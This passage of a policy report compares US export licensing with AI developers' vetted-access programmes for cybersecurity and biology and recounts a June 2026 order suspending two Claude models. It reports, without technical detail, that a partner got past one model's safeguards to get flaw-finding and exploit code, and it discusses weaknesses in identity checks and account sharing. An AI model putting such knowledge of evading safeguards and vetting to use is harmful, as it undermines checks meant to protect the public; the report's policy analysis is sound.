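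### Using the procedure for AI access

An AI developer could copy much of Chen's licence when it gives a vetted user access to sensitive answers. Suppose a virologist at a vaccine company wants a model's help with a dangerous virus. The developer could approve her by name for one project, list the viruses and kinds of help the approval covers, and end her access when the project finishes or she leaves the company. It could also log her questions and the model's answers. This would be much safer than giving everyone at her company permanent access to every biological topic.

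A provider of hosted access can enforce some of these conditions better than Chen's employer can. The provider can check each request before the model answers, whereas the employer can't listen to every conversation between engineers. The provider can also close the virologist's account within seconds of learning that she has changed jobs, but she would keep whatever she had already learned, as Chen would.

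The government's procedure would be far too slow for most AI users. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, and a popular model can have millions of users. The general licence is a more realistic example for large groups, because people who meet published conditions can start immediately and send the government the details later. But later reporting is poorly suited to the most dangerous biological help, because the user might need only a few answers and could get them all on the first day.

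The greatest difficulty is that the developer must approve the virologist before the model has written any answers, whereas Chen's employer can remove a chapter that exceeds her licence. The developer can forbid help with making a virus more transmissible, but an innocent question about why a vaccine candidate failed might still lead the model to explain a mutation that would do this. A filter would have to detect such an explanation in an answer that no specialist had seen.

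The condition limiting Chen to the "minimum needed" would be hard for a model provider to apply, for the same reason. Chen's manager knows the project and can judge whether she needs a particular document. The provider would have to judge whether the virologist needed each answer, often from only her own description of the experiment.

Just Security describes a similar difficulty with AI companies' own foreign staff: a company can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the stricter ITAR. It suggests companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons-related tests while still letting them use the models for other work. This restriction is cruder than Chen's licence because it excludes a person from a whole activity, but nobody has to predict the model's answers.

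A developer would also have to decide whether a user's approval should extend to newer models. BIS's 2024 rule lets existing staff see future versions of the same technology, which makes sense if each version is a modest improvement on the last. But a new AI model may be able to plan experiments that its predecessor could not. If the virologist's approval carried over automatically, she would gain access to abilities that nobody considered when vetting her.

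## How AI developers verify users and assign access

A virologist who wants an AI model's help with a dangerous virus applies to the company that runs the model, not to BIS. Anthropic and OpenAI both have trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology, and they assess applicants mainly on where they work and what they want to do. Neither company lists citizenship among its criteria, although Anthropic limited its strongest model to US organizations for part of 2026.

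### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its most capable model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which only vetted users can use. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 versions were the same model with different safeguards.

When a Fable user asks about a restricted subject, Anthropic's filters usually send the request to Opus, a less capable Claude model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had deliberately made the filters cautious, so they might also catch some legitimate security work. By September, the company had relaxed them, and the public could use Fable to look for software flaws but not to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. The filters also flagged harmless medical and basic biology questions 85% less often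 than when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic still sent professional life-sciences research to Opus.

Anthropic's tests give some idea of what ordinary users lose. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. Both are the same model, so the gap probably comes from tasks that the filters passed to Opus. In biology, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside organizations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A scientist without access to Mythos would have to do this work with a weaker model.

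Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In one exercise, it paired PhD biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor but had not reached the next risk level in the company's safety policy, and it kept the restrictions on research biology.

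This arrangement makes access easy to reverse, because Anthropic can give a customer more help by changing the filters on that customer's account and can later change them back.

### Three levels of cybersecurity access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, all of which include Mythos. These professionals' work includes penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does.

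| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
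| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every access level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with virology. BIS similarly licenses a person only for particular technology.

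An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and describes its security work. Anthropic asks for more evidence for Red Team Access. A testing firm can offer a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. It also needs public information about its services and proof of recent work, such as a client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile.

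These requirements mostly concern the employer and the work. The list of things applicants must prepare doesn't include ownership, but in September 2025 Anthropic changed its general terms to exclude companies more than 50% owned by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China.

In October 2026, Anthropic published reasons it might refuse an organization access. It considered local law and the risks that the capabilities would be diverted or that the organization could be forced to share its access. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. Export officials worry about diversion too, but Anthropic assessed the organization and did not mention the citizenship of its staff. By December, the company had removed the list from the programme's page, which makes it harder for rejected applicants to work out why they were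 rejected.

Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. It exempts some organizations that already have permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention. Approvals have no expiry date, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Biology and the government's role

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives scientists access to Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research and development. Other safeguards, including those on cybersecurity, stay in place. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more life scientists.

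The government also helps review every application for Specialized Access, the top level of the cybersecurity programme. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't state on the programme's page who decides if it and the government disagree about an applicant.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's earlier scheme for giving Mythos to organizations that protect important software. In October, Anthropic said it would move Glasswing members to Specialized Access without reviewing them again for its current models. Similarly, in 2024 BIS let foreign staff keep access to newly controlled technology they were already using.

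### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI describes two levels of access in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for the lower level, Daybreak Blue, which covers work such as studying malicious software and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and is open only to organizations, with a few exceptions. An organization with Red needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model.

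Individuals must be at least 18 to get trusted cyber access from OpenAI. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks their government ID and runs "know your customer" checks, similar to those banks use. Since September 2026, individual members have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device.

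OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risk, and also considers whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This last factor concerns benefit to others rather than trust, so a programmer who maintains free software used by thousands of companies might do better on it than an equally honest programmer at a small company. BIS, by contrast, asks a licence applicant what the company hopes to gain.

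Approved users still get the ordinary safeguards until they or their administrator turn Daybreak on. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they can do this for a single request. This is a mild version of BIS's rule that a foreign employee should receive only what the job requires, although here the user decides when access is needed.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether a user's approval carries over to new models. In November 2026, Daybreak Blue relaxed the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which required Daybreak Red. Anthropic's October page extended each access level to "new models moving forward". OpenAI's approach avoids applying an old approval to new abilities. However, independent researchers can get Blue but generally can't apply for Red, and so can't get relaxed safeguards on the newer model.

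For biology, OpenAI has one access programme for its main models and a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, which it offers for frontier life-sciences research. For the main models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their employer and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission. SecureBio's BioTIER has a similar middle tier.

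Under the terms, OpenAI also asks the institution to confirm that staff can report misconduct, that it regularly reviews who has access, and that a named person watches for insider threats. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. That deadline is much shorter than the yearly reporting schedule BIS sets for employers of foreign quantum researchers.

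A retired virologist working alone would have no institution to vouch for her, and even an institution's backing might not have been enough for the access OpenAI offered in June 2026. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limited it to "select institutions" that had service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could make useful work considerably harder for some researchers.

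### Access outside the United States

Anthropic did not always restrict Mythos by country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported on 2 June that the company was giving an early version to 150 more organizations based in 15 countries. That brought the total to about 200 organizations.

The government issued its order barring foreign nationals later that month and lifted it on 30 June. Anthropic then made Fable available worldwide again but restored Mythos 5 only for an initial group of approved US organizations, according to HLTH (2026). Mythos 5.1, released in September, was also limited to US organizations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to add other organizations in the US and abroad.

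The cybersecurity programme appears to have reopened to foreigners since then, at least at the two lower levels. In December, Anthropic did not list a US location as a condition. Individuals could prove their identity with a national identity card, which the United States doesn't issue. Penetration-testing firms could qualify through CHECK, a British government scheme. For biology, the September announcement gave no date for admitting scientists outside the United States.

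A company's location could still count against it. Suppose a Canadian bank that employs a Chinese citizen and a Chinese bank that employs a Canadian both apply for access. If Anthropic still considers whether someone could compel an organization to share its access, the Canadian bank would probably have a better chance of approval. The deemed-export rule depends on the employee's nationality, so it could favor the Chinese bank.

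### How the programmes compare with a licence

The table sets the programmes beside the deemed-export licence that Chen's employer needed.

| Gate | Who decides | What counts | How long approval lasts | Options after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export licence | BIS, after other departments have had a chance to review | The technology, the person's country and background, the job, the risk of diversion | Until the licence expires, or sooner if the person's visa or job ends | Respond to BIS's reasons, then appeal within the Commerce Department |
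| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top level | Identity, security work, evidence of expertise, account security | No fixed term; Anthropic can withdraw it | Reapply after seven days |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government | Professional work in the life sciences; a US organization, as of September 2026 | No term announced in September | No appeal announced in September |
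| OpenAI: Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity, intended use, risk, benefit to cybersecurity | No stated term | No stated appeal |
| OpenAI: biology research | OpenAI | Identity, employer, research purpose, controls on insiders | No fixed term; OpenAI can end it | No stated appeal |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, while BIS took an average of 62 days over the applications it handled in 2025. Anthropic's figure is only a target, but the gap is large enough that the companies are very probably faster for simple cases.

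BIS gives rejected applicants more protection than the AI companies do. Under the EAR, it must explain why it intends to refuse a licence, and the applicant has 20 days to respond before the refusal becomes final. The applicant can then appeal to the official who heads BIS. The companies do not promise to explain a refusal or to have a second reviewer consider it. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund.

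Anthropic lets people reapply after a week, which helps honest applicants who sent the wrong document but also gives dishonest ones more chances. If a review caught 90% of false applications and each attempt were independent, someone who applied five times would have about a 41% chance of getting through. The true figure should be lower if Anthropic recognizes the applicant, because it can then compare the new application with the old ones.

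### What an identity check can prove

A photo ID and a selfie are good evidence that a real person with that name applied, but much weaker evidence of the facts an export official would want.

A passport proves that its holder is a citizen of the country that issued it. It doesn't show other citizenships, the order in which the person acquired them, or permanent residency elsewhere. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a provider that relied on the passport alone could check the license requirements for the wrong country.

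Anthropic also accepts driver's licences, most of which don't show citizenship, so it couldn't apply the deemed-export rule using only the documents it now collects. It would have to ask a very large number of customers about their immigration status and check their answers.

None of these documents would reveal a postdoc's undisclosed contract with a foreign military laboratory. OpenAI requires institutions to give accurate information and report changes, which gives it grounds to cut off a customer that lied, but the postdoc's university may not know about the contract either.

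Checks on organizations have similar gaps. A registration number shows that a company exists but not necessarily who controls it, and an email address at the company shows only that the applicant has an account there. A security certification shows that a tester knows how to attack computers, which makes the stated job more believable but also means the tester could do more damage.

A user's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. It can examine a team's past reports, but it can't see every future agreement. Its ban on requests with "stated malicious intent" doesn't catch users who keep their intent hidden.

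An AI developer can sometimes learn more from what users do after approval than from their applications. Suppose a hospital gets access to investigate malicious software on its own network, and its account is then used for three weeks to look for flaws in a bank's website. If the developer has records of this, it can ask the hospital why, whereas deemed-export officials rarely have such evidence.

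Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic plans to have customers store some of these records in cloud systems they control and normally do any human review themselves. This protects trade secrets and patient records. It could also work well against a rogue employee, because the employee's managers know what the job involves. But if the managers were misusing the model, they would be reviewing their own use.

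### Shared accounts and resellers

BIS requires a separate application for each foreign employee, but Anthropic can approve a team of 75 through a single application. Anthropic verifies the organization and the person who applies, and the organization's administrator then adds the other users. On Anthropic's Team plan, which is for smaller groups, approval automatically covers everyone on the account.

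Anthropic is stricter at the higher levels. Administrators can add only people from the team named in the application, and every administrator counts towards the user limit. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all its approved projects lose access until it removes the extra users. The organization must also confirm that it has run background checks. Anthropic still relies on the customer to choose its people well, much as the State Department relies on foreign employers to screen their staff for substantive contacts.

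Passkeys and frequently replaced access codes make it harder for a thief to use a verified account, but they do less to stop a verified user from lending it to a colleague. Limits on the number of users make sharing easier to notice. Identity checks should make it more expensive to open many false accounts. Anthropic reports that people who copy models through distillation often use thousands of false accounts.

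According to the technology site Botcrawl, OpenAI warns that it has less direct knowledge of the user and their purpose when someone reaches a model through another company's platform. It may therefore limit access to its more permissive models on those platforms. OpenAI also bans Daybreak customers from reselling access or putting it into products for their own customers, and directs companies that want to serve outsiders to a separate partner programme.

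Anthropic allows some work for clients but must approve each service separately. In a managed service, a security firm's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report. The client never types a question or sees the model's raw answers. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model. It does not yet allow products that let customers write their own requests, because a verified firm could then pass on requests from people nobody had checked.

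The rule about finished reports doesn't work when the report itself contains dangerous information. A report on repairing a bank's network could do little harm to anyone but the bank. But if a consultancy wrote a report on making a virus spread more easily, the client would have the dangerous information without using the model. A similar rule for biology would need to limit what reports could contain.

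### Companies as judges of legitimate work

There is a good case for vetting people by purpose, since a US citizen who wants to attack a hospital's computers would pass a citizenship check. The same person would have to invent a company with a credible history of authorized testing, or work for a real one, to get Red Team Access. An Iranian doctoral student could get help with vaccine research because her laboratory is reputable and her project is genuine.

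AI companies are also in a good position to do the vetting. They know what their models can do, can compare a customer's requests with its application for access, and can change the criteria within days if they find a new risk. A government office would also find it hard to manage the number of users. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

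The main objection is that a private company decides whose work is legitimate. Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Axios also noted that selective access lets the companies make money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

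OpenAI says that buying its services doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, which reduces the risk that a rich customer can pay to get in. But the company still earns money from the applicants it approves, while other people would bear much of the harm if it approved the wrong one. Wrongly rejecting a small laboratory would also cost OpenAI only one subscription, even though the laboratory may lose a year's work.

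The companies may also have to judge their competitors. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in customers' software. A rival that wants to build a similar product on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval, and can't yet get it if its customers would write their own requests. Anthropic has a reasonable safety argument for this rule, since it can't vet the rival's customers directly. But it would also profit from applying the rule too strictly, and a rejected rival can't ask an independent body to review the decision.

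The problem may be worse in biology. Universities, funders and safety committees already decide which experiments to approve, and they can examine the laboratory as well as the application. OpenAI's requirement that research fit the institution's mission makes sense as a fraud check, because a furniture company asking about viruses would be suspicious. But it could also count against honest work that is unusual for the institution, such as a computer-science institute's first vaccine project.

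Anthropic's partnership with the government involves someone outside the company in some decisions. This doesn't necessarily make those decisions fairer to applicants, who may not know whether the company or the government objected. A scientist in Germany could also have her access to a commercial research tool depend on American foreign policy, even if Anthropic has no doubts about her work.

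## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein, it was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later.

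Anthropic had released both three days earlier, with stronger safeguards on Fable than on Mythos. The table shows who could use each version, based on the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A few Glasswing members |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organizations |
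| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations at first |

### The letter of 12 June

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period that often precedes a new regulation. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

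Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter four days later. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that Anthropic needed a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports and would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

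Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which isn't quite what Lutnick wrote. A Chinese citizen with a green card is not a foreign person under the EAR and could lawfully have kept using the models. Lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model counts as an export, but if it does, the order's words "any destination worldwide" might have covered an American using the models on holiday in France. To apply the order as written, Anthropic might have needed to know each user's citizenship, immigration status and location.

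The order allowed foreign access with a licence, and Lutnick included instructions for applying. But at the rate it handled applications in 2025, BIS would need almost 33 years to review a million users individually.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its other models running. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

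A hurried check would have been risky. Suppose a model has 50 million foreign users and its developer builds a check overnight that stops 99% of them. The other 500,000 would still get in, and because civil liability is strict, the developer could face a fine for each of them.

Anthropic also couldn't simply keep serving American businesses. It knew which organizations were using Mythos 5, but a US bank may employ Indian or Canadian engineers, and any of them might be using the model. On a Friday evening, the bank would have had to confirm the status of every employee with a login.

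A government that wants to bar only foreigners from a hosted service has to give the provider time to collect documents first. Without that time, the rule becomes a ban on everyone, including Americans at home. A provider could prepare for such an order, but only by collecting immigration details it might never need.

The restriction on Anthropic's own foreign staff was easier to apply, because an employer already has their work papers.

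### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

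Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign person, so a Canadian programmer needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) adds that is-informed letters have usually dealt with specific customers, such as a Chinese company that might be involved in weapons work.

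A rule against Russians alone would be easy to evade on a service that doesn't check identities, because a Russian officer could open an account under a Canadian name. Commerce could use this to defend barring all foreign nationals, but the officer could pretend to be American just as easily. The argument therefore supports shutting the model off for everyone, and the deemed-export rule gives Commerce no power over an American using it at home.

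Section 4817 fits a worldwide control better because it concerns technologies rather than countries, but it requires an interagency and public-notice process. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what authority it had for bypassing it.

Commerce also had to show that the models were controlled technology. Mayer Brown notes that if the models themselves were the controlled item, Commerce would be treating an AI model, rather than just its weights, as technology for the first time.

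Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order's legal basis was. Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein thought Commerce had at least a plausible legal framework. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after the letter was published, calls the legal backing novel and uncertain, partly because Lutnick had not explained what foreign military intelligence would do with the models.

### How serious the safeguard failure was

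David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account of the government's concern. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards, a failure he considered serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. He wrote that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort, and InfoQ (2026) quotes him as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return as soon as possible.

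The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards and used Fable to find software flaws, but called the failure narrow. It said on 12 June that the flaws were minor and already known. After reviewing the evidence with the government for two weeks, it said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned.

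Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

Alex Stamos, a security researcher at Stanford and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and similarly found no risks beyond those posed by other public models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis.

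This is good evidence that Amazon's results alone gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have done with the same method. Anthropic reported that the method exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, but the company had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. Still, more public evidence supports its account than the government's, because Lutnick gave no evidence in his letter and Sacks offered a description rather than test results.

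It is harder to tell whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. The company didn't mention a request to fix it in its statements of 12 and 30 June, and the four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had made one.

If Sacks was right about the danger, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to contain it. American criminals in the United States lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

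### Reactions from allies and critics

Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. It had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the order cut off one of the organizations best placed to find further problems.

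A week before the order, the administration had issued a national-security memorandum meant to stop companies from disabling AI systems the US military depended on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic do much the same thing to America's allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the order baffling because the same officials had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China.

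The government may also have been separately concerned about some of Anthropic's foreign partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says that US officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to organizations with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A restriction on Chinese citizens would not have addressed this concern, because the company's staff could all be South Korean. But Commerce could have addressed it by naming the company, as it usually does in is-informed letters.

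Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but he gave no reasons for the order, so outsiders had little evidence of another motive.

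### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion told the court that it had instantly lost the main tool for developing its product, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

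Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block while the case continued, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion did not sue Anthropic. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act.

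Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from certain sanctions. That argument might have helped if the government had turned to its sanctions powers, but the protection is in a different statute from the one Lutnick cited.

The court never ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

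Legion sued 11 days after the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The encryption cases of the 1990s ended in much the same way, with the government changing its rules before the courts settled the constitutional question. A future order could do a great deal of damage in a similarly short time and also escape court review.

### The exemptions of 26 June

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter removing the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor reported that more than 100 US institutions were approved, including large companies and government agencies.

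At least for the organizations on the list, Commerce had replaced a test of nationality with one of affiliation. An Indian engineer at an American bank on the list could now use Mythos, while one at a bank not on the list still needed a licence. Anthropic could apply the new test because it only had to check a customer's name against the list, and each customer then chose which employees to trust.

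According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce evaluated "diversion risks" before granting the exemptions. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first. This makes some sense, because Commerce knew which organizations would get Mythos, while anyone could sign up for Fable. But it left ordinary users without Fable for several more days, although Amazon's results apparently gave them little they couldn't get from other models.

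### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day and at first gave access only to a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had requested the limited release and that OpenAI had shared the participants' names with officials.

News reports described more government control than OpenAI did. O'Brien reported that only about 20 customers had access and that the Trump administration had approved them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving customers one at a time. OpenAI's wording could also mean that it chose the customers and the government merely did not object.

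OpenAI agreed to the limits, so no is-informed letter was necessary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick two days before the announcement. The company objected to the limits as a long-term arrangement, arguing that they keep the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. It accepted a short delay because it thought this was the best route to a general release within weeks.

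The order against Anthropic probably made such requests harder to refuse. A company that has seen the government take a competitor's models offline has a strong reason to accept a shorter customer list. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use new models, without a law or oversight.

### How the controls ended

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Lutnick explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

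The practical change was a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own AI testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new filter also interrupted more harmless programming work. The dispute had begun with a rule about who could use Fable, but it ended with this change to what Fable would do, which Anthropic applied to Americans and foreigners alike without needing to check anyone's nationality.

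Anthropic also made commitments to the government, which the law firm Steptoe describes as conditions of Fable's return. Officials would get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards. Anthropic promised to report serious safeguard failures and patterns of misuse quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. These commitments give officials a better chance of finding a problem before a model has millions of users.

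### The executive order and its missing criteria

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of new models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

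Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They would also work with officials to select those partners. Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get access, so the public might wait longer than that. O'Brien described the 30 days as coming before public release.

Under section 3(c) of the executive order, this process does not authorize a mandatory licensing system for AI models. Commerce's letter to Anthropic looks inconsistent with that, but it may not have violated the order. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves powers that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore claim that its power to require a licence came from the 2018 Act. This distinction gives developers little reassurance, because the government can invite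 them to take part voluntarily and later require a licence.

Other companies could learn very little from the June letter about how to avoid a similar one. Lutnick did not specify a prohibited ability, a test the models had failed or a level of protection that would satisfy him. The four House members asked him what criteria he would use to withdraw the requirement, who would decide, and whether models with similar abilities had faced the same evaluation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

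Commerce had some reason to keep details private, since publishing a way past a model's safeguards would help attackers, but it could have published the standard and kept only the method secret. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, the control list's temporary category for newly restricted items, once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then compare its model with the same entry.

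Anthropic proposed another standard, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a safeguard failure on four questions:

- How much does it let someone do beyond what existing tools allow?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find the method?

Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests were right, because weaker models produced the same results. A method that let a beginner attack many power grids would score much higher. The proposal would give officials a score to cite when they act, which developers could dispute. But companies that sell models were writing the proposal, so a government would have good reason to set the thresholds itself.

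The process under the executive order still lacked public criteria in October. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no established test for becoming a trusted partner. It also objected that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. It recommended that federally funded research centres assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish qualifications for trusted partners, based on what the partners do.

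Published qualifications would matter most to small organizations. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might need covered models to defend their systems. A large bank can have its lawyers ask officials why it isn't on the list, but a rural hospital may never learn what it would have to change.

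## What the rule costs universities

Most university research in the United States needs no deemed-export licence because, under the fundamental research exclusion, the EAR and the ITAR do not apply to results that a laboratory intends to publish. The rule starts to burden a university when a sponsor wants control over what the researchers publish or who may join the team.

### The fundamental research exclusion

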